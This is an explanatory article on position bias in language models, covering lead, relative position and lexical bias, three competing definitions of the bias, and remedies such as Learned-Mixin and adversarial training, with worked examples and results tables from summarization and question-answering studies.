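# Position bias in generative language models: lead bias, relative position bias and lexical bias

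## How language models are prompted, fine-tuned and tested

A language model has position bias when its output depends on where information appears in the input more than the task justifies. For example, a model asked for the notice period in a ten-page contract may answer correctly when the clause is on page one and wrongly when the same clause is on page six. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and nearly absent when models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

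### Tokens, prompts and generation

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the system picks a word, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. After "all" is added, the probability that the next word is "the" is 0.77.

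Language models process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which Jurafsky and Martin put at 50,000 to 200,000 entries for typical systems. Most English words are a single token, but rarer ones are split into pieces, so "lower" might become "low" and "er". When researchers refer to a position inside a model, they usually mean a place in this sequence.

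A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. It often contains an instruction and labelled fields that identify each part, and sometimes a few worked examples (demonstrations). For a task that compares two sentences, the prompt might be "Premise: A woman is slicing bread. Hypothesis: A woman is asleep. Label:". The final field makes a label the likely continuation. To classify, the system compares the probabilities of the permitted labels at that point. If "entailment" has a probability of 0.02, "neutral" 0.03 and "contradiction" 0.45, dividing each by their sum of 0.50 gives 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, so the answer is "contradiction".

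So even classification is text generation with a very short output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, write every task in this one form. With *x* for the task input and *y* for an output of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

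In the textbook's example, the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

### Attention, the causal mask and position encoding

Most current language models are transformers, the type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step at which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Jurafsky and Martin explain the need for it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The vector for "it" has to draw on "chicken"; change "tired" to "wide" and it has to draw on "road". To work this out, the network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The score between token *i* and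 token *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

A model that is learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In a four-token text, the first token can attend only to itself and the fourth can attend to all four. Models that use this mask throughout, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, are called decoders. An encoder, such as the older BERT, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole input.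 An encoder-decoder reads the input with an encoder and writes the output with a masked decoder.

Attention on its own ignores word order. It computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so without a mask each word would get the same result in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Position encoding adds information about order. The simplest version learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's own vector, so "fish" in third place is represented by the vector for "fish" plus the vector for position 3. Other versions encode the distance between two tokens instead. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the most common of these is rotary position embedding. It takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position.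 If the query at position *i* is rotated by *iθ* and the key at position *j* by *jθ*, their dot product depends on position only through (*i* − *j*)*θ*. Position therefore has the same effect on the dot product for tokens 5 and 8 as for tokens 105 and 108. Each pair of entries has its own *θ*, so some pairs rotate faster than others as distance increases.

### Extractive and generative models

Much of the older research on position bias concerns extractive models, which take their output directly from the input text. An extractive question-answering model predicts the tokens where the answer starts and ends, and an extractive summarizer selects whole sentences. A generative model produces its output token by token and may quote the input, paraphrase it or generate unsupported content.

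An extractive model selecting a span from a 400-token passage has 80,200 options, whereas a generative model writing a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47. Liu and colleagues say that methods against position bias in extractive models hardly carry over to generative ones because the output space is so large. Position bias is also harder to observe in generative models. An extractive model outputs a position, but with a generative model, a researcher must first decide which source sentences a summary sentence draws on, a step known as source attribution. A paraphrase that merges three sentences may have no clear attribution.

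### Fine-tuning and shortcuts

Pretraining on huge amounts of text produces a model that can do many tasks passably. Fine-tuning trains that model further on examples of one task, each consisting of an input and a reference output. To calculate the usual training loss, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the reference output, then add up the results. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and it may already have had general training in following instructions.

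The loss depends only on the probability of the right output, so a model can reach a low loss by relying on shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right output in the training data but has no reliable link to the task. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes shortcut learning as the use of simple, non-robust decision rules that hinder generalization. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) lists other names for it, including "right for wrong reasons" and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

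Fine-tuning on a skewed dataset can teach a model position bias. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 100 questions, each about a ten-sentence document, and the answer is in the first sentence for 90 of them. If the model always answers from the first sentence, and always picks the right phrase when the answer is there, it gets 90 questions right without searching the document. If it instead searches the whole document and finds the answer 80% of the time, wherever it is, it gets 80 right. Training therefore favours the shortcut of answering from the first sentence. The ten exceptions do little to prevent this, because a large network can memorize them.

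An ordinary test would not catch the problem, because test items usually come from the same source as the training data and have the same skew, so the shortcut again scores 90% and the honest method 80%. The difference appears only when the team separates test items that contain the cue from those that don't. On the biased split, where the answer is always in the first sentence, the shortcut scores 100% and the honest method 80%. On the non-biased split, the shortcut scores 0% and the honest method still scores 80%. Real models mix the two methods, so the gap between their scores on the two splits is smaller. A gap alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because items without the cue may just be harder. Running the base model on the same two splits helps. If fine-tuning raises the score much more on the biased split, a shortcut becomes the more likely explanation.

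Skewed datasets are common. Liu and colleagues blame limited budgets, and some of the skew comes from the way people write.

### Five tasks and four scores

Five tasks recur in the research on these biases.

- Summarization: the model reads a document and writes a short version of it.
- Conversational question answering: the model reads a document, the earlier questions and answers about it, and a new question, which it has to answer. The sentence of the document that the answer rests on is the grounded utterance.
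- Conversational question generation: the model reads the document and the conversation so far and writes the next question.
- Knowledge-based conversation: the model writes the next turn of a dialogue and must base it on a document that comes with the dialogue.
- Natural language inference (NLI): the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.

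NLI has a fixed set of labels, so models can be scored by accuracy, the share of items they label correctly. But if one label is much more common than the others, a model can get high accuracy by always choosing it. On 90 entailments and 10 contradictions, a model that always answers "entailment" has an accuracy of 90%. Its macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, is 50%.

Free text needs a comparison with a reference answer, and the three usual scores differ in how strict they are. Take the reference "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" and the output "at Waterloo Napoleon lost badly". Exact match gives 1 if the two strings are identical, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Here it gives 0. F1 counts shared words in any order. Four of the output's five words are in the reference (precision 0.8) and all four of the reference's words are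 in the output (recall 1.0). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.89$$

ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for judging summaries, does depend on word order. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example this is only two words ("Napoleon lost" or "at Waterloo"). Precision falls to 2/5, recall to 2/4 and the combined score to 0.44, though some implementations give recall more weight. All three scores depend more on wording than on truth, so "Bonaparte met defeat in Belgium" would get zero on each of them despite being true.

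### The three biases

Lead bias is a tendency to draw output from the beginning of a document. For example, a model asked to summarize a match report might reword the opening paragraph about the final score and leave out the captain's broken leg, mentioned near the end.

A model with relative position bias performs worse when the distance between the answer and a reference point was rare or absent in training. In a conversation, the reference point can be the location of the previous answer. For example, a cook asks a chatbot about step 3 of a recipe and then asks how long the dish should rest, which is in step 9. The model was trained on follow-up questions whose answers were close to the previous answer, so it gives the simmering time from step 4.

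A model shows lexical bias when it predicts from particular words, or from words that two texts share, instead of from meaning. A trigger word is one that is strongly correlated with one label in a dataset. If "nobody" mostly appears in contradictions, a model may answer "contradiction" whenever the word occurs. It would then give the wrong label for the premise "The café has closed and everyone has gone home" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in the café", because the premise entails the hypothesis.

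Liu and colleagues treat lead bias, relative position bias and lexical bias as forms of position bias, and test a single remedy for all three on eight datasets. The first two clearly fit the name because they concern where the answer appears. Lexical bias seems to be more about which words occur. Liu and colleagues include it because, in a generative model's prompt, a trigger word in the hypothesis comes after the field "Hypothesis:", which they count as a positional clue. Their claim that the three biases are one problem depends on this short argument.

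## Three definitions of position bias and where they disagree

Researchers need a way to tell how much dependence on position the task justifies before they can call it a bias. They have used three tests, and a model can pass one and fail another. Some researchers compare a model's scores on answer positions that were common in its training data with its scores on positions that were rare or absent. Others reorder the input and check whether performance changes. Others compare the parts of a document that a model uses with the parts that people use.

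### Position bias as a learned shortcut

Under the shortcut definition, a model has position bias if it has learned from skewed training data where answers usually are, and does worse when the answers are elsewhere. The clearest example is in *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a stretch of the passage. Of its 87,599 training questions, 28,263 have their answer in the first sentence. The team fine-tuned one BERT model on only those questions and another on a random sample of the same size. On SQuAD's development set, which has answers in all positions, the model trained on first-sentence questions scored 37.48 F1, and the model trained on the random sample scored 85.06.

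The table gives BERT's F1 scores separately for the 3,637 development questions with an answer in the first sentence and the 6,933 others. It includes three remedies, which the next part explains.

| Training of BERT | First-sentence answers | Later answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence questions only | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Same, with random positions | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Same, with product of experts | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
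| Same, with Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |
| Full training set | 88.68 | 88.61 | 88.63 |

BERT scores almost the same on both groups after training on the full dataset, so the questions with later answers aren't harder. The drop to 12.12 therefore comes from the training data.

Two changes to the training passages restored most of the lost F1. Ko and colleagues raised it to 81.90 by shuffling the sentences of each passage, which spread the answers out. They also raised it to 81.18 by cutting off every passage after its first sentence, even though BERT still saw answers only near the start of the input. BERT could now usually find answers much later in a passage, so unfamiliar positions can't be the main problem. More likely, the full passages taught BERT to reject later sentences, because it saw them throughout training and they never contained the answer. Ko and colleagues don't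 recommend either change as a cure. A model can't learn to reason across several sentences from passages that are cut short or scrambled, and finer biases, such as a preference for certain word positions, could remain.

The other two models in the study failed in the same way. BiDAF, an older, non-transformer network, scored 27.92 after first-sentence training and 70.52 after training on the random sample. XLNet, a transformer that encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, scored 45.27 and 88.32, so relative encoding helped a little.

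### Random positions, product of experts and Learned-Mixin

Random-position training is meant to weaken the link between answers and position numbers. For each training input, Ko and colleagues drew 384 numbers at random from BERT's 512 positions, sorted them and assigned them to the tokens in order. F1 rose only to 50.49, probably because the numbers don't vary much. The tenth token, for example, gets a number around 13, give or take two, and the first sentence still has the lowest numbers. A later version, in *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification* (2023), shifts the whole sequence by a single random offset, so a text might start at position 7 in one training step and 300 in another. Liu and colleagues compare their own method with random positions, among others.

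The product of experts instead aims to make the shortcut useless to the main model during training. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias-only model, whose only input is the suspicious cue. They then train the main model together with it, and use the main model alone at test time.

The justification is a short piece of probability. Write *c* for the label, *x<sup>b</sup>* for the features that carry the bias and *x<sup>−b</sup>* for everything else in the input. Then:

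$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x^{b}, x^{-b}) &\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^{b} \mid c, x^{-b}) \\
&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^{b} \mid c) \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is Bayes' rule. The second assumes that, once the label is known, the biased features and the rest of the input are independent. The third applies Bayes' rule again and drops a factor that doesn't depend on *c*. If all labels are equally common, *p*(*c*) drops out as well. What remains is a product of two predictions, one from the unbiased part of the input and one from the bias. Nobody can usually build an input with the bias removed, so the first prediction isn't available directly. But the bias-only model supplies the second, and if training fits the product to the data, the main model should take on the role of the first. With *p* for the main model's probabilities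 and *b* for those of the bias-only model, the training loss uses

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Suppose there are two candidate answers, one in the first sentence and one in the fourth. The bias-only model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the main model gives each 0.5. The products, rescaled to add up to 1, are again 0.9 and 0.1. If the first-sentence answer is right, the loss is only 0.11 and training pushes the main model weakly towards it. If the fourth-sentence answer is right, the loss is 2.30 and the push towards it is strong. The push is proportional to the error in the combined probability, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Without the bias-only model, the error would be 0.5 in both.

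The independence assumption often fails. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding two tokens to natural language inference data. The first usually indicated the correct label, and the second marked the items where the first was unreliable. The bias-only model received only the first token. The main model learned to use the second to predict the bias-only model's mistakes, and cancelled them by lowering the probability of whichever label the first token indicated. In a test where the first token was random, the main model gave that label an average probability of 22.5% on items marked unreliable, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

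Their solution, Learned-Mixin, lets the main model decide for each input how much weight the bias gets:

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p + g(x)\log b), \qquad g(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,w \cdot h}\right)$$

*h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the input, and *w* is a vector learned with the model's other parameters. The function *g* is always positive, so the model can't reverse the bias. When *g* is 1, the result is the plain product, and when it is near 0, the bias-only model has almost no effect. In the test with the unreliable token, the average probability was 34.5%, close to the ideal. However, the main model can set *g* near 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues also tried adding a penalty that grows as the weighted bias prediction becomes more even across labels.

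Ko and colleagues calculated the bias from the training data instead of training a bias-only model. They took the fraction of answers found in each sentence position, which for the first-sentence set is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the others, and used these numbers in place of log *b*, although the real log-probabilities would be 0 and minus infinity. In the plain product, this multiplies the probability of each first-sentence token relative to the rest by *e*, or about 2.7. Because the answer was always in the first sentence during training, BERT still gained by learning that rule with so small a factor, and F1 reached only 42.24. With Learned-Mixin, *g* averaged 7.42, which gives a factor of about 1,670, and F1 recovered to 81.64.

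This is close to the 81.18 from cutting off the passages, perhaps for the same reason. The factor favours the first sentence so heavily that the later sentences hardly compete with it during training, so BERT gets little training in rejecting them. Here, though, BERT still reads the whole passage.

The recovery isn't always so complete. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN articles, Ko and colleagues made two training sets of 17,000 questions each. BERT scored 27.99 after training on first-sentence answers and 56.15 after training on later ones. Learned-Mixin raised the first-sentence model's score only to 44.50. It can also lower scores on first-sentence answers, as it did for XLNet on SQuAD, from 87.24 to 82.05.

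### Position bias as failed invariance

The invariance definition doesn't mention training. It concerns inputs made of interchangeable parts, such as the options of a multiple-choice question or a set of retrieved documents, and requires performance to stay the same when the parts change places. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, the input is a query *q* with *K* segments *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>K</sub>*. A permutation π puts the segments in some order, which gives the input *x*<sub>π</sub>. With *f* for the model, *M* for the score and *y*\* for the right answer, permutation invariance means that for any two orders π and π′,

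$$\sum_{x} M(f(x_{\pi}), y^{*}) \approx \sum_{x} M(f(x_{\pi'}), y^{*})$$

With 20 documents there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, so nobody tests them all. The study instead moves the segment that holds the answer from one position to another and calculates the average accuracy *e*<sub>π</sub> for each placement. Its measure of position bias is the spread between the best and the worst placement:

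$$\Delta = \max_{\pi} e_{\pi} - \min_{\pi} e_{\pi}$$

If a model scores 70% when the right option is A, 64% when it is B, 61% when it is C and 66% when it is D, Δ is 9 points. In the study's English multiple-choice tests, Δ ranged from 1.0 to 56.9 points. Δ can't be negative, so chance differences always push it up, and a Δ of one or two points on a small test means little.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, use a stricter version of the definition, which requires the model to choose the same option for each question in every order. (Decision models return a probability for each option on a list and write no text.) They use two measures that have no counterpart in Δ. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in every order tested. The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs of orders for which its answers differ.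 *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) also defines position bias by changed predictions, and applies this definition to the order of worked examples in a prompt and to the numbering of labels.

### Position bias as a mismatch with human choices

The mismatch definition comes from research on summarization, where the parts of the input aren't interchangeable and a preference for some positions may be correct. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) match each sentence in the model's summaries and in human summaries to the article sentence it most likely came from, then measure the distance between the two distributions over the article. By this definition, a model has position bias only if it relies heavily on sections that the human summaries don't use.

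Suppose human summaries take 70% of their sentences from the first tenth of the article. Under this definition, a model that does the same has no position bias, while one that draws evenly on the whole article does. The definition therefore depends on having good human references. If the human summarizers stopped reading after a few paragraphs, a model that drew on the same paragraphs would count as unbiased.

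### Four cases that separate the definitions

A news summarizer may take most of its summary from the opening paragraphs, where journalists put the gist. Chhabra and colleagues call this "desirable behavior" when the human summaries do the same, as in the CNN/DM news dataset. In XSum, another news dataset, the human summaries draw on the whole article, so the same behavior counts as bias. Under the shortcut definition, the summarizer is biased if it still takes the lead when an article's gist comes late. On ordinary news, its summaries look the same as those of a summarizer that selects the lead for its content, and match the human ones equally well, so the mismatch test can't tell the two summarizers apart. The invariance definition doesn't apply, since the sentences of an article aren't interchangeable.

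Many models have a U-shaped accuracy curve. They answer best when the relevant document is at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it is in the middle. Since the documents could have been in any order, this is position bias under the invariance definition. It is harder to say whether it is a learned shortcut, because nobody has counted where the useful information was in the pretraining data, and there may be no skew. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that in a 24-layer network with random weights, the first and last tokens already had much more influence on the output than the middle ones. The causal mask gives early tokens many routes through the layers to the final position, and the last token has a direct route. But influence here means how much the output changes when a token's input vector changes slightly, which is different from accuracy, and an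 untrained network has no useful accuracy to measure.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the last few items did best near the end of the list, which fits the shortcut definition. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, although the task gave every position equal weight. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy curve became U-shaped. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, showed no preference for the beginning. So in these experiments, only the right-hand side of the U came from skewed training.

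An average can also hide changes in single answers. Take ten questions with two options each. On five of them a model is right only when the correct option comes first, and on the other five only when it comes second. Its accuracy is 50% either way and Δ is 0, though every one of its answers depends on the order. Real models show a milder form of this. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave 1,700 multiple-choice questions to six language models and two versions of Jev, a commercial decision model. Each question appeared in eight different orders. No model's accuracy varied by more than 2.59 points. They separate the net change in accuracy from the total number of changed answers:

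$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \frac{n_{WC} - n_{CW}}{N}, \qquad T = \frac{n_{CW} + n_{WC} + n_{WW'}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of questions, *n<sub>CW</sub>* is the number of answers that go from correct to wrong, *n<sub>WC</sub>* the number that go from wrong to correct, and *n<sub>WW′</sub>* the number that switch between two wrong options. When the researchers reversed the options, 56 of GPT-6.1-sol's answers went from correct to wrong, 62 went from wrong to correct, and 52 switched between two wrong options. The model answered six more questions correctly, which raised its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while 10% of its answers changed.

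Some of those changes are not due to order, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Song, Zheng and colleagues therefore also asked every question eight times in the original order. The share of questions with more than one answer was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition for the six language models, but about 26 points higher for the two versions of Jev. Without this control, the flip rate would greatly overstate the language models' position bias.

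In random orders the correct option moves around, so a fixed preference for option A also averages out. Δ would detect that preference because it holds the correct option in one place, but it doesn't detect effects that differ from question to question, which can be large. Liu, Go and colleagues trained a decision model on data in which the correct options were spread evenly over all positions. Across seven datasets it averaged 67.9% accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy was 57.5%, a loss of 10.4 points. Correcting for a general preference for certain positions didn't reduce the loss, so they attribute most of it to position effects specific to particular questions. Averages can also hide such effects under the other two definitions. For example, a summarizer that uses the beginning where people use the end, and vice versa, can match the human distribution perfectly.

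Stories are different again, because the order of their sentences carries meaning. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) shuffled 50 five-sentence stories by their best writers and had five people put each one back in order. People restored the original order in 95.2% of the 250 attempts, and in 82.4% of attempts on a random sample of stories. Shuffling a story therefore damages it, so a model that does worse on the shuffled version isn't necessarily biased. One could reply that a good enough reader would restore the order and lose nothing.

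That reply fails when the question is about order. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, gave two Llama models all of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asked which of two passages came first. For passages far apart, both models were right at least 70% of the time. The models did about as well when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences and asked about the new order, so they were mostly using position rather than plot. A model that kept its original answers after the shuffle would get many of them wrong. The shortcut definition still makes sense for stories, since a team could train a model only on questions about the opening scene and then ask about the ending.

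### Which definition Liu and colleagues use

Liu and colleagues use the shortcut definition. They test on a biased and a non-biased split, and a method succeeds if it raises scores on the non-biased items while roughly keeping those on the biased ones. Ko and colleagues used the same kind of split, but Liu and colleagues apply it to generative models, which Ko and colleagues had expected to suffer less from position bias. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues also cite GPT-3.5's poor performance on information in the middle of a long input, which is a failure of invariance that their splits don't measure.

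Results under one definition don't carry over to another. The decision model that Liu, Go and colleagues trained had no skew in answer positions to learn from, but its answers still depended on the order. Conversely, a model with a small Δ can still learn a shortcut later. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found small spreads in large models as released, but didn't fine-tune them on skewed data. BERT did equally well on early and late answers after training on all of SQuAD, but failed on late answers after training on the first-sentence questions.

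Remedies don't carry over from one definition to another either. Liu, Go and colleagues removed order effects completely by preventing the options from attending to each other, without lowering average accuracy. That works for a list of options but not for an article, whose sentences depend on the ones before them. Learned-Mixin, as Ko and colleagues used it, requires the positions of the answers in the training data, which nobody has for a released model with a U-shaped curve.

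The choice of definition matters most for lexical bias. A researcher can divide test items by whether they contain the word "nobody" as easily as by where the answer is. A model that does worse on the items without the word has probably learned a shortcut, but that result alone isn't evidence that the shortcut involves position.

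## Lead bias and the beginning of a document

News reports usually start with the most important facts and leave the details for later. Journalists call this structure the inverted pyramid. Because of it, an article's opening sentences (the lead) often summarize it well. Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization via Multi-Stage Training*, give an example of an article whose lead is a good summary and one whose lead is not. In a report on a Bangladesh cricket victory, the first three sentences are almost identical to the human-written summary. Another article opens with "Standing up for what you believe. What does it cost you?", but its human-written summary is about an Indiana pizzeria that closed after an online threat.

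A summarizer with lead bias draws on the opening in both cases. Chhabra and colleagues point out that the research has no formal definition of lead bias. Most researchers assume that a model has it if most of its summary sentences come from the first few sentences of the document, often the first three. A good summary of the cricket report would also meet that condition.

### Extractive summarizers and the news lead

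Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, trained neural networks to select whole sentences from news articles, Reddit stories, office meetings and medical papers. On CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 58% of the sentences that one of their best models selected were also in the lead summary, which is the first 100 words of the article. Yet 28.3% of the training sentences that best matched the human summaries came from the second half of the article.

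They then trained the same model on documents with shuffled sentences and tested it on normal documents. On CNN/DM, the overlap with the lead summary fell to 35.2%. The table shows ROUGE-2 recall, the percentage of the human summary's two-word sequences (bigrams) that also appear in the model's summary.

| Dataset | Lead summary | Model, normal training | Model, shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
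| CNN/DM (news) | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| New York Times (news) | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| DUC (news) | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Reddit (personal stories) | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| AMI (meetings) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

After shuffled training, the model did worse on all three news datasets than a program that copies the first 100 words. On Reddit stories it lost almost nothing, although Kedzie and colleagues found about as much overlap with the lead there as on CNN/DM. So a large overlap doesn't prove that a model relies on position. (The Reddit test set had only 48 stories, however.)

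When Kedzie and colleagues removed every noun from the input of a similar model, its score on CNN/DM news articles fell by only 0.1 points, from 25.4, while its score on meetings fell from 5.5 to 3.8. They concluded that the news models had mostly learned to recognize the style of an article's opening.

Shuffling also breaks the connections between sentences, so the lost points might have had another cause. To test this, Grenander and colleagues also trained BanditSum, an extractive model that selects three sentences, on reversed articles. The scores are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which compare single words, bigrams and longest common subsequences.

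| Training on CNN/DM | Test: original order | Test: shuffled | Test: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first three sentences) | 32.68 | 22.81 | 17.94 |
| Original order | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 |
| Shuffled | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 |
| Reversed | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 |

BanditSum learned to summarize articles with their sentences in reverse order almost as well as normal ones, even though reversed articles make little sense. It had learned to take sentences from the end, and its score collapsed on articles in normal order. Broken connections between sentences therefore explain little of the loss when sentence order changes. The model trained on shuffled articles did about equally well on every order, but on normal news it scored three points lower than the model that could use position, so sentence position is useful information for summarizing news.

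### Attempts to weaken the bias

The summarizer BanditSum took 69.87% of its sentences from the first three in the document. Grenander and colleagues compared every possible choice of three sentences with the human summary, and the best choice overlapped with the first three by only 27.24%. They tried two remedies to reduce this bias.

The simpler method was to train BanditSum on shuffled articles for two rounds, then on normal articles for two more. This had almost no effect on its ROUGE scores, and its overlap with the lead rose slightly, to 70.77%. Two rounds of normal training were apparently enough for the model to relearn its lead bias.

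The other remedy adds a term to the training loss. For each sentence *s<sub>i</sub>* in an article of *n* sentences, they calculate its average ROUGE score *r* against the human summary *G*, and turn these scores into a distribution:

$$P_R(i) = \frac{r(s_i, G)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(s_j, G)}$$

The added term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this distribution and the model's own distribution over sentences. It is large when the model gives almost no probability to a sentence that shares many words with the human summary, wherever that sentence appears. Overlap with the lead fell to 65.13%, and ROUGE rose by 0.15 points on average. On the 100 articles whose best summary sentences came latest, the score rose from 21.63 to 21.96, while the best possible choice of sentences would have scored 42.21. A cruder penalty, which only penalized overconfidence, reduced the overlap just as much and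 reached 22.12 on the late articles, but its overall gain wasn't statistically significant.

Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, tried to remove position from the model's internal representation of each sentence. They first train a summarizer in the usual way. Next they freeze it and train a small second network, the adversary, to guess from a sentence's vector which tenth of the article it comes from. Then they freeze the adversary and update the summarizer with the loss

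$$L = \beta L_{\text{summary}} + (1 - \beta) L_{\text{adversary}}, \qquad \beta = 0.9$$

The first term rewards selecting the right sentences. The second rewards vectors that give the adversary no information about position, so that it assigns each tenth of the document a probability of 10%. Training repeats these steps with several adversaries, because with only one, the summarizer still encoded position, but in a different way.

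They trained on CNN/DM and tested on both CNN/DM and XSum, a BBC news dataset in which the best sentence is less often at the start. Each score is again the average of three ROUGE scores.

| Model | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (three sentences on CNN/DM, one on XSum) | 31.45 | 9.96 |
| Standard transformer | 32.27 | 10.32 |
| Same, with only position as input | 31.29 | 9.91 |
| Same, without position encoding | 29.24 | 11.42 |
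| Same, with Learned-Mixin | 32.05 | 10.29 |
| Same, with shuffled pretraining | 32.27 | 10.47 |
| Same, with the adversary | 32.18 | 10.61 |

A model given only the position of each sentence, without its words, loses just one point on CNN/DM. Learned-Mixin didn't help here, although it recovered most of the lost score when Ko and colleagues used it on first-sentence questions. The adversary raised the score by 0.29 points on XSum and lowered it by 0.09 on CNN/DM. Removing position encoding had much larger effects in the same directions.

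Xing and colleagues consider lead bias completely fine if the summarizer will only be used on documents with the same bias, but a problem if the documents come from other sources. The results in their table support this, although the gains are small and all the models only select sentences. Liu and colleagues later tested a remedy on generative summarizers.

### The distance between model and human choices

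To apply their mismatch definition, Chhabra and colleagues divide each article into *K* = 10 segments of nearly equal length. Each segment gets *N*/*K* of the article's *N* sentences, rounded down, and any leftover sentences go one each to the first segments. In an article of 23 sentences, the first three segments have three sentences each and the other seven have two. Chhabra and colleagues then match summary sentences to article sentences and count the matches in each segment, which gives one distribution for the model's summaries and one for the human summaries.

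The measure of position bias is the Wasserstein distance between the two. Picture each distribution as a row of piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. For segments in a row, it can be calculated from the cumulative shares *F*(*k*), the fraction of matches in the first *k* segments. With one step between neighbouring segments as the unit of length,

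$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{human}}(k) \right|$$

Suppose human summaries take 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of their sentences from the four segments of a document, in order. Model A takes 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The cumulative shares over the first three segments are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for people and 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the model, so the distance *W* is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Model B takes 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%. Its cumulative shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and its distance is also 0.6, although it draws on later text than people do. The distance doesn't show whether a model favors earlier or later text, so a researcher has to look at the distributions to know whether it has lead bias.

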